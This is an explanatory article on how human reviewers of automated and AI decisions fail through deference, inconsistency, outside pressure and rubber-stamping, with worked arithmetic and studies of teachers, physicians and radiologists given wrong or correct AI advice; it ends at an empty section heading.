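# How Human Reviewers Undermine Automated Systems: Deference, Inconsistency, Outside Pressure and Lent Authority

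## What a human reviewer is for and how review can fail

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what a computer system has decided or recommended. The system may be a fixed formula, a statistical score or an AI model. The reviewer can approve, change or reject its output, before or after it takes effect. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from what the system recommended or ranked first. Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and police forces all use human review, and many of them are allowed to use an automated system only if a person reviews its output.

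That condition is based on the expectation that the reviewer will catch the system's mistakes and leave its correct decisions alone. Research on human reviewers only partly supports this expectation.

### Why institutions add a reviewer

The most obvious reason to have a human reviewer is to correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a legal study of why regulators put people into automated decisions, give the example of MIDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for fraud. MIDAS accused people and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, the figure was 44%, which is still a very high error rate. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not cleanly measure what the reviewers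 contributed.

A reviewer may also have information that the system lacks. A program may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that the surgeon can give a blood transfusion. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, or in a hospital with no blood supply, even though the program is working as designed.

Another reason to have a human reviewer is the wish to treat people as individuals. Some lawyers hold that a consequential decision made by machine is an affront to dignity, and that having a human decide is itself a mark of respect. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more persuasive, in which respect depends on what the person does, such as hearing the applicant's side or making it possible to contest the result. On that version, a reviewer who signs without opening the file shows the applicant no respect.

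Finally, institutions want someone to be answerable. This is fair when the reviewer has the power, information and time to decide. When the reviewer lacks them, the result is what the researcher M. C. Elish called a "moral crumple zone": the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a collision, and so protects the system and the people who designed or bought it. Crootof and colleagues add other reasons for having a reviewer, including slowing a process down, saving jobs and showing that somebody has done something about automation. They suspect that many reviewers now serve mainly the last of these purposes. They also complain that policymakers rarely say which job they want a reviewer to do, which makes it impossible to tell whether the reviewer is doing it.

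Two of these purposes conflict. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky's account of judges, teachers, police officers and social workers, who must apply the same rule to everyone and also respond to the individual case. Doing more of one means doing less of the other, and no formula sets the right balance. Agencies adopt algorithms largely to treat people consistently, then add a reviewer to restore discretion. An exception that looks humane in one case is unequal treatment if the next applicant, with the same facts, does not get it. Judging an override fully therefore requires looking at other cases too.

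### When the reviewer steps in

Different forms of review give the reviewer different chances to be useful. In one form, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, so the reviewer sees every case, including a great many routine ones.

When a reviewer has the power to override a system, its output stands unless the reviewer intervenes, so they have to notice the problem in time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when it first warned her, 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about the limit of human reaction time. She had been looking down, allegedly at her phone. Criminal and civil liability fell on her and not on the company.

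Review on appeal comes after the decision, when the person affected asks for it. Green objects that this puts the burden on people already harmed by the decision, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain. Appeals are also one-sided, since few people contest a mistake in their own favour.

In any of these forms, the reviewer's part may be large or small. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reviewer: one who can only let the process run or halt it, one who makes a single judgement at the end, and one who exchanges questions and answers with the system along the way. They prefer the last because it exposes more of how the system reached its result, but they concede that the more the human's and system's contributions mix, the harder it becomes to trace who was responsible for a bad outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the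 EU's own institutions, advises matching the form of review to the stakes. Its checklist (EDPS, 2026) reserves the most formal and fail-safe review for processing that puts people's rights at high risk.

The review described so far concerns single decisions. A radiologist who corrects one report does nothing about the next thousand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes this real-time work from systemic oversight, in which developers study results in bulk and retrain or redesign the system. A third kind, institutional oversight, is the public justification and approval of a system before anyone uses it.

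### The arithmetic of review

Take decisions with only two possible answers, such as grant or refuse, and suppose that a mistake in either direction costs the same. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong. Let *c* be the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of the system's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Out of all decisions, the reviewer repairs *e·c* and spoils (1 − *e*)·*w*. Review raises accuracy only when

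*e·c* > (1 − *e*)·*w*

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors fixes 20. If the same reviewer wrongly reverses 4% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 38 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 68. This reviewer would not seem reckless, because they left 96% of the correct decisions alone. If they wrongly reverse only 1% of the correct decisions, they add about 10 errors, the total falls to about 40, and review helps.

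Dividing both sides by *e·w* gives *c*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. The right-hand side depends only on the system and rises steeply as the system improves.

| System's error rate | *c*/*w* must exceed | Highest *w* that review can bear if *c* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

A better system therefore needs a more selective reviewer. This adds to the irony, noted in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), that designers build many of these systems to outperform the human experts who then oversee them.

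An equivalent test is easier to apply. With two possible answers, review improves accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In the first example, fewer than half were right (20 of 58). An institution can estimate this share by auditing a sample of its overrides, but the audit will miss the errors that the reviewer let through.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and Gaube and colleagues both treat the problem as one of signal detection, the theory of how an observer picks out a faint signal from noise. In that theory, *c* is the hit rate and *w* is the false-alarm rate. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious tends to raise both. Raising *c* without raising *w* requires better grounds for telling good outputs from bad. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the information needed to tell them apart reaches the reviewer,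 whether the reviewer notices it, and whether the reviewer interprets it correctly.

Experiments show that reviewers can easily lower accuracy by reversing correct calls (*w*). In a lie-detection task in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy reached only 76%. They must have reversed about 16% of the model's correct calls, or more if they also corrected any of its errors.

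*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two procedures on ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In the first, people received the AI's answer as advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they rejected its answer 80% of the time if it was wrong, but they also seldom accepted it if it was right. In the second, a person and the AI answered independently, and another person settled any disagreement. These tiebreakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time. The second procedure was still more accurate, because the tiebreakers tended to confirm the AI's correct answers, which far outnumbered its wrong ones.

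Review sometimes works well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which is a court ruling against a party who has not responded to a claim. Users caught most of the tool's mistakes, and they gained more by accepting its correct recommendations than they lost by accepting wrong ones. But the study compared them with people working unaided, who did worse than the tool on every requirement. That is an easier standard than the inequality above, which compares the reviewed system with the system alone. Gaube and colleagues use the word "synergy" only for a pairing that does better than both the person alone and the system alone.

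The required ratio of 19 at a 5% error rate assumes, for simplicity, that all errors do equal harm. If each error the reviewer fixes would have done ten times the harm of each error the reviewer introduces, the required ratio falls to 1.9. A hospital, for example, may reasonably accept many needless second scans to find one missed haemorrhage.

### Four ways review fails

Deference means accepting the system's output when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. As deference spreads, *c* falls towards zero. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated source more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence justify. Another is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer seen, whether it came from a machine or a person. For example, a teacher who reads a colleague's mark before settling on her own may be anchored by it. Because the two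 causes are easy to confuse, researchers can attribute deference to automation bias only after comparing how people respond to the same answer from a machine and from a person.

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which the reviewer fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which the reviewer follows a wrong output despite evidence against it. The distinction comes from aviation research, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. If an institution has its reviewers check only the cases that a fraud detector has flagged, they can clear the innocent, but *c* is zero for the frauds that the detector missed, however carefully they check.

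One experiment comes close to measuring *c* directly. Dratsch and colleagues, whose work *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of the images correctly, and inexperienced readers 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test images, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures do not apply directly to clinical practice.

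Differences between reviewers can also lead to inconsistent override, which means overruling the system in some cases but not in others that are alike in every respect the rule counts. Here *c* and *w* vary with who reviews the case, or with features of the case that ought not to matter, and averages hide this variation. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are split evenly between two reviewers, one with a *c* of 60% and a *w* of 1%, the other with a *c* of 20% and a *w* of 7%. Together they fix 20 errors and spoil 38 correct decisions, as in the worked example. But the first fixes 15 errors and spoils about 5 correct decisions, while the second fixes 5 and spoils about 33. The outcome for each person therefore depends partly on which reviewer gets the case. Even if two such reviewers together raised accuracy, the agency would lose some of the consistency it bought the system to provide.

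Outside pressure is influence on a reviewer from politicians, superiors, customers or voters that is unrelated to the merits of the case. It shifts *c* and *w* to suit somebody's interests, and detecting the shift requires counting each kind of decision separately. If a manager wants fewer benefits paid, the reviewer may let wrongful refusals stand, which lowers *c* for refusals, and may overturn correct awards, which raises *w* for awards.

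EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes this kind of pressure in Poland's job centres, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories of support from 2014 to 2019. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to claim back supposed overpayments, targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. The targets discouraged careful checking without dictating individual decisions, and many employees passed the notices without proper review.

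Lent authority is the acceptance or legal standing that a decision gains from a person's sign-off, whether or not that person examined it. It does not depend on *c*. Rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without examining them, sets both *c* and *w* to zero, so accuracy stays where the system left it, but the decision now has a responsible person's name on it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI had contributed to it, so an institution has reason to make a person visible in the process even if that person changes nothing. Green surveyed 41 oversight policies and concludes that oversight requirements legitimise faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors pass the blame to junior staff.

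A reviewer with a high *c* and a low *w* earns the standing that the signature confers. But an outsider sees the same signature whether or not the reviewer has earned it, and counting overrides may not reveal the difference. If a system errs once in a hundred decisions, a reviewer who corrects 80% of its errors and wrongly reverses one correct decision in a thousand will overrule it in fewer than 1% of cases. Near-total agreement can therefore result from either careful review of a very good system or rubber-stamping.

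## Teachers checking grades attributed to AI

Giving reviewers plainly wrong outputs is one way to tell careful review from rubber-stamping. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, did this with 1,339 working teachers in Greece.

### The experiment

Each teacher saw one student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject. A checklist marked each of the five parts as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could find the fair grade by counting. The work came with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, four parts were correct and the student deserved an 8. In the lenient version, one part was correct and the student deserved a 2.

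The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system. They assigned both the label and the version at random, and nothing else about the exercise changed within a subject. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

The main outcome is the distance between that grade and the fair one, which Goulas and colleagues call the grading fairness gap:

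gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who leaves the 5 unchanged has a gap of 3 in either version. In the harsh version, a teacher who raises it to 7 has a gap of 1, and one who overshoots to 10 has a gap of 2.

| Proposed grade of 5 | Mean gap, colleague label | Mean gap, AI label | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
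| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

For harsh errors, the AI label made the gap larger. The two means differ by 0.20, but Goulas and colleagues report an effect of 0.30 because they used a regression that adjusts for differences between the groups. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but with 677 teachers some differences remain by chance. For example, one group may have more teachers from a county or subject where grades tend to be close to the fair one. Comparing teachers within the same county and subject area raises the estimate to 0.26. Also adjusting for age, gender, education, experience and how generously each teacher had graded an earlier sample exercise raises it to 0.30.

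The headline figure of 22% is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the 1.38 under the colleague label. The raw difference of 0.20 would give about 14%. Both figures fit the data, since 0.20 lies well inside the interval, and the effect could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the published size to two-thirds larger. The result held when the researchers moved the benchmark for a fair grade from 8 to 7 or 9.

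The mean gap does not show how many teachers missed the error, so the experiment does not give the share of errors corrected, *c*. A gap near 1.4 could arise if almost half the teachers left the 5 alone and the rest corrected it fully, or if everyone moved it about halfway. A larger gap does mean that more of the error remained after review.

### Separating the machine from the number

Teachers who had the correct answers in front of them, and who believed that another teacher had proposed the 5, still ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade on average. Automation bias therefore cannot explain all of the 1.58-point gap under the AI label.

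The gap under the AI label can be divided into three parts. The first is how far teachers would have strayed from the fair grade with no proposed grade, perhaps because they give credit for effort or dislike failing students. The second is anchoring on the 5, whoever proposed it. The third is any extra pull from believing that a machine proposed it. Subtracting the colleague-label gap from the AI-label gap removes the first two parts, as long as they are the same under both labels. This leaves 0.20 points, or 0.30 after adjustment, as the only part that can be attributed to the belief that a machine proposed the grade. This remainder is less than a fifth of the total gap under the AI label.

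Goulas and colleagues say the teachers in their study anchored strongly on the proposed grade. The teachers probably did anchor on it, but the study cannot measure how strongly, because no group graded the work without seeing a proposed grade.

In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper with a made-up report from an AI-text detector. Teachers gave the paper 73 out of 100 when the report put the AI-written share at 7%, 61 when it put the share at 87%, and 52 when it also highlighted four stock sentences in red. Teachers who saw the higher percentage also rated the paper's logical structure lower. The study had no comparison report attributed to a human, so it cannot isolate the effect of attributing the report to a machine.

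These effects are much larger than the one in Greece, but they measure something different. A high detection score is a claim about who wrote the paper, so a teacher who believed it had some reason to mark down originality, but much less to mark down the logic. A colleague's remark that the paper was almost certainly AI-written might have lowered the marks just as far. Du and colleagues attribute the drop to both anchoring and automation bias, but their design cannot show how much each contributed.

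### Why the direction of the error might matter

For lenient errors, the label made no significant difference. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that teachers corrected overly generous grades "equally well" whether the label was AI or a colleague. But under both labels, teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the 5 was too lenient than when it was too harsh. Under the colleague label, the mean gap from the fair grade was 1.93 points, so almost two-thirds of a three-point error remained. Reluctance to give a student 2 out of 10 may explain some of this.

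The non-significant result for lenient errors also does not rule out an effect of the label, because the interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41 and so includes the 0.30 found for harsh errors. To show that the label matters more in one direction than the other, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects. The two separate estimates differ by 0.41, with a standard error of roughly 0.28 if the groups are treated as independent, so the difference would not be significant. Goulas and colleagues tested the difference directly, using all the teachers together, and report that it is significant. The evidence for the asymmetry therefore depends on that combined model, and it is weaker than the evidence that the AI label widened the gap for harsh errors.

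The public record does not show that anyone predicted the asymmetry. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered the trial before it began. They planned to divide 600 teachers into two groups, one for each label, and measure how close teachers stayed to the first grader's mark. The registration does not mention harsh and lenient versions, though some of its fields are closed to the public. Advance registration therefore supports the comparison of labels more than the contrast between harsh and lenient versions.

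### The puzzle of the distrusted machine

After grading, the teachers rated whoever had supposedly proposed the grade of 5 on five qualities: ability, good intent, fairness, responsibility, and how easy the grade's reasoning was to follow. They rated the AI below the colleague in both versions. Their views of AI grading in general were also slightly negative. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for whether it was ethically acceptable. Yet they stayed closer to the AI's harsh grades than to the colleague's. Megalokonomou told Dolan that distrust hadn't made the teachers more vigilant.

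Goulas and colleagues looked for an explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here a rating such as ability. The analysis multiplies the AI label's effect on the rating by the change in the gap for each extra point of rating. For harsh errors, the product was 0.22 for ability and 0.14 for responsibility, or 73% and 47% of the total effect of 0.30.

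Those shares add up to 120%, so they cannot be separate portions of the effect. Teachers who rated a grader highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on the others, so the two figures partly overlap. Teachers also gave their ratings after choosing a grade, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged may have justified that choice by rating the grader as able. Goulas and colleagues accept that the analysis is only suggestive.

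It also seems inconsistent with the ratings. The proposed explanation is that the AI label made a harsh grader seem more competent, and that teachers defer to competence. But on average, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when it was harsh. If the label lowered the ability rating, the product can be positive only if teachers who thought less of the grader corrected less of its error, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. The paper makes both statements and does not reconcile them.

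Megalokonomou puts this more simply in *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's account of the study, saying that people read strictness in an AI as competence but don't see leniency the same way. The ratings suggest another possibility. Teachers rated a harsh colleague lower than a lenient one, but their opinion of the AI hardly changed. The AI may have gained nothing by being strict, and teachers may have been more willing to correct a colleague who had treated a student unfairly. The experiment cannot decide between these explanations because it shows only that the two labels had different effects, not which one moved the grades. Either way, if a school replaces a human first marker with an AI, harsh mistakes may get less correction than they do now.

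The teachers' distrust may also have come from moral concerns unrelated to the error in front of them. Of the teachers whose comments expressed reservations, three in four raised such concerns, mainly that an AI cannot take account of illness, learning difficulties or trouble at home. A teacher with these concerns could still expect an AI to add up five marks correctly.

### Which teachers deferred most

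The effect of the AI label on harsh errors was largest among humanities teachers, at 0.53 points. It was 0.49 among teachers who rated their technological skills highly, 0.46 among those under 51, and 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate. The effect was small and not statistically significant among science and mathematics teachers, older teachers, those less confident with technology, and those without a postgraduate degree.

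Monash Business School presents this as one of the study's most striking findings, since schools might expect their younger, technically confident staff to be the best judges of AI, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups do not differ significantly from each other, and the intervals for younger and older teachers overlap. Goulas and colleagues also advise caution. The figures are still evidence against the assumption that being comfortable with technology protects a reviewer from deferring to it.

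### From one exercise to real grading

The task took a few minutes, concerned an invented student and had no consequences for anyone. The reward was a €0.50 donation to charity per completed survey. An obvious objection is that teachers would have counted the marks properly if a real grade had depended on it.

Higher stakes may do little to reduce anchoring. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on anchoring and three other common reasoning errors. Some could earn a bonus worth more than a month's income, a hundred times the usual payment. These students spent about 40% longer on the questions, but their anchoring did not measurably decrease. They did significantly better on only one task, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers that a little more thought can correct.

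The Greek exercise may resemble those puzzles more than a typical anchoring task, because the checklist made the right answer easy to find. Real stakes might therefore shrink the overall gap. It is harder to say whether they would shrink the difference between the labels, since carelessness alone should affect both labels equally. A teacher's stakes also differ from a cash bonus, because a student may complain and the teacher has to face the class again.

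Other differences between the exercise and real grading could make teachers defer either more or less in practice. Real grading seldom comes with a checklist, and a teacher who is unsure of the right grade has less basis for rejecting the machine's suggestion. But a teacher who uses the same tool all year can learn where it goes wrong, and one who knows the student may notice that a 5 looks odd. The teachers in the sample were also older than Greek teachers in general, averaging 49 rather than 40, and more likely to hold doctorates.

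The experiment also does not measure *w*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reverse, because every proposed grade was wrong. Rejecting good advice can be the more common mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public, who all received advice from an AI. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups discounted correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

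The same team has registered a trial that would fill part of this gap. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) planned to recruit 1,500 teachers. Some would grade without an AI suggestion, and the rest would get suggestions, some right and some wrong. This would show how far a proposed grade pulls teachers from the grade they would have given unaided, and how often they reject good advice. But no group sees a colleague's grade, so the trial could not separate anchoring from automation bias. A second registered trial, *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), studies an eight-week training programme and also shows teachers AI grades of varying strictness. Neither registration gives results.

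## Physicians given wrong advice by AI

A doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis rarely has anything like the checklist that revealed the right grade to the Greek teachers, and must weigh the advice against symptoms, test results and their own knowledge. In experiments, doctors have both followed wrong advice and given good advice less weight than it deserved.

### The trial in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with ChatGPT's diagnostic recommendations available for each. Half of the physicians got the recommendations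 unaltered, while for the other half the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six.

The researchers registered the trial as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* and planned to give the AI's advice subtle errors that a trained doctor should still be able to identify. If doctors could not identify the errors, accepting them would not count as deference.

Three physicians scored the answers as percentages without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in this first version of the paper. On the top-choice diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

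Only half of the altered set contained errors, so the average understates how much the bad recommendations misled physicians. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the group given the altered set did about 28 points worse on the flawed ones.

The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and were free to ignore its recommendations and use conventional resources. About 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The rest never saw the errors and could not have been misled by them, so the loss among those who did consult it was probably larger than the overall loss.

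The course may still have helped. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial had no untrained group, and doctors without the course might have lost more.

### Wrong advice from any source

*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), another registration of the trial, treated a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A doctor given a false laboratory result, or a senior colleague's confident mistake, will also reason worse than one given correct information. The 14-point gap may therefore have little to do with the advice coming from a machine.

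Settling this would take a third group of physicians who read the same flawed text but believe a colleague wrote it, as in the comparison made with the Greek teachers. The objection would be right if they did as badly as the group who believed the text came from ChatGPT. A fourth group, given no recommendations, would show how many mistakes physicians make unaided, and so whether the flawed advice did more harm than the sound advice did good.

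An earlier experiment, using chest X-rays, compared how physicians respond to advice they think is from an AI and advice they think is from a colleague. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Six suggestions were accurate and two were not. Human experts wrote all of them, but half of the physicians believed they came from an AI and the other half believed they came from an experienced radiologist.

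Wrong advice sharply lowered accuracy under both labels, with no significant difference between them. Of the 138 radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% got both cases right. Among the 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who had less training in reading X-rays, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, yet they relied on it just as much. The Greek teachers similarly rated the AI below a colleague but left more of its harsh errors in place.

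These results support the objection, but they do not rule out some extra effect of the machine. Gaube and colleagues report standard errors large enough that the label could have changed a radiologist's odds of a correct diagnosis by as much as a factor of two. Several paragraphs of fluent argument from a chatbot may also persuade in ways that a labelled diagnosis beside an X-ray does not.

The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger to patients, since a wrong diagnosis harms the patient whoever suggested it. If doctors follow wrong advice from anyone, a course on the failings of language models addresses only part of the problem. A hospital that replaces a colleague's second opinion with a more accurate AI could also make fewer mistakes overall, even if its doctors defer to both equally.

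Some researchers use a narrower measure that requires the doctor to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes counting only the cases in which wrong advice overturned a person's correct first answer. This leaves out mistakes the doctor would have made anyway. A study using this measure would still need a group with a human adviser to answer Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

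### A warning light for doubtful advice

In June 2026 the Pakistani team posted a second trial, which tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 physicians trained in using AI. This time both groups got deliberate errors in three of the six cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a confidence score with a coloured light.

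Three language models from different developers rated their confidence in each recommendation, and their average rating determined the colour. According to the registry entry of the same name by Lahore University of Management Sciences, red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%.

The physicians with the reminder and the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight or about as large as the loss in the first trial.

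That figure combines the sound and the flawed cases, so it does not show whether the warnings did harm when the advice was right. A doctor who sees an orange light beside a correct diagnosis may abandon it. The average gain over six cases would be 7.6 points if the warnings added 15.2 points on flawed cases and changed nothing on sound ones, but it would also be 7.6 if they added 20.2 points on flawed cases and took away 5 on sound ones.

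These two possibilities look the same in the trial because half of the advice was wrong. With a system that is wrong in 5% of cases, the harmless version of the warnings would raise the average score by about 0.8 points, and the harmful version would lower it by about 3.7. A hospital would need separate results for cases where the advice was correct to tell which version it had.

The lights are also an automated system, so a physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may have reasoned about the patient or may have deferred to three models instead of one. The trial tested the reminder and the lights together, so it cannot show which of them worked. Researchers had also planted the errors, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than the mistakes a model makes by itself. If the three models share a gap in their training data, they could all give full confidence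 to the same wrong answer, which would turn the light green.

### The mammogram study of 2023

Before these trials, the best-known evidence that doctors follow wrong AI advice came from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In that experiment, 27 radiologists saw 40 test images with ratings from a supposed AI, and 12 of the ratings were wrong. The ratings used BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Before the test, the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the AI.

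| Readers | Number | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, though the last row covers just five readers. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study. No group rated the images without suggestions, so the study shows how far accuracy fell relative to reading with good advice, not relative to unaided reading.

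The third column gets less attention than the fourth, but it shows the opposite error, which is rejecting correct suggestions. When the suggestion was right, readers in every group gave a different rating about a fifth of the time. This is *w*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers reverse. Applied to the 40 test images, the inexperienced readers' rates mean about two errors fixed and almost six correct ratings made wrong. These readers would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, even though the system was wrong 30% of the time. Some of the reversals may be ordinary disagreement about neighbouring categories, but that also lowers accuracy when the system is right.

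A later study used a commercial AI instead of a simulated one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led by Yan Chen had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms, first alone and then with the tool six weeks later. With the tool, the readers made more errors of omission, as their median detection rate for cancers it had missed fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly less visual attention to those cases.

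However, the readers improved on the tool's false alarms. The share of wrongly marked images of healthy women that they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The tool showed a suspicion score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured them. Chen's team had chosen many cases that the tool got wrong, so the size of both changes may differ in a normal clinic.

In routine screening, AI support can still do more good than harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or through the standard two readings without AI. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Some of the radiologists may well have deferred to the AI when it was wrong, but the AI's help in finding cancers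 outweighed any resulting harm.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

When an AI is more accurate than the doctors who use it, ignoring it is a worse mistake than deferring to it. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score on difficult cases was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a more recent trial, by Everett and colleagues (2026), in which AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, although physicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

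Doctors in such trials may have asked the chatbot poor questions, so the results do not show that they rejected good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, removed that uncertainty by putting the AI's prediction on the screen. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability that each condition was present. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probability, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The AI had only the X-ray, and the researchers planted no errors in its predictions.

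Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Its predictions moved the participants' estimates about 18% closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average distance from the correct answer by 4%.

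Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the prediction helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but worsened their performance when the probability it gave was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, and worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how a radiologist combines the two sources:

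log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds)

Odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the AI makes that prediction for patients with the condition as for patients without it. A reader who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1, provided the likelihood ratio reflected only what the AI adds to what the reader already knows. The reader shows automation bias if *b* is larger than *d*, and what the researchers call automation neglect if *b* is smaller.

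The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. Underweighting alone cannot explain the cases in which the AI made radiologists worse, because a reader who only underuses good evidence still gains from it, though less than they could. The formula fitted best on the assumption that the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

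### Counting the same evidence twice

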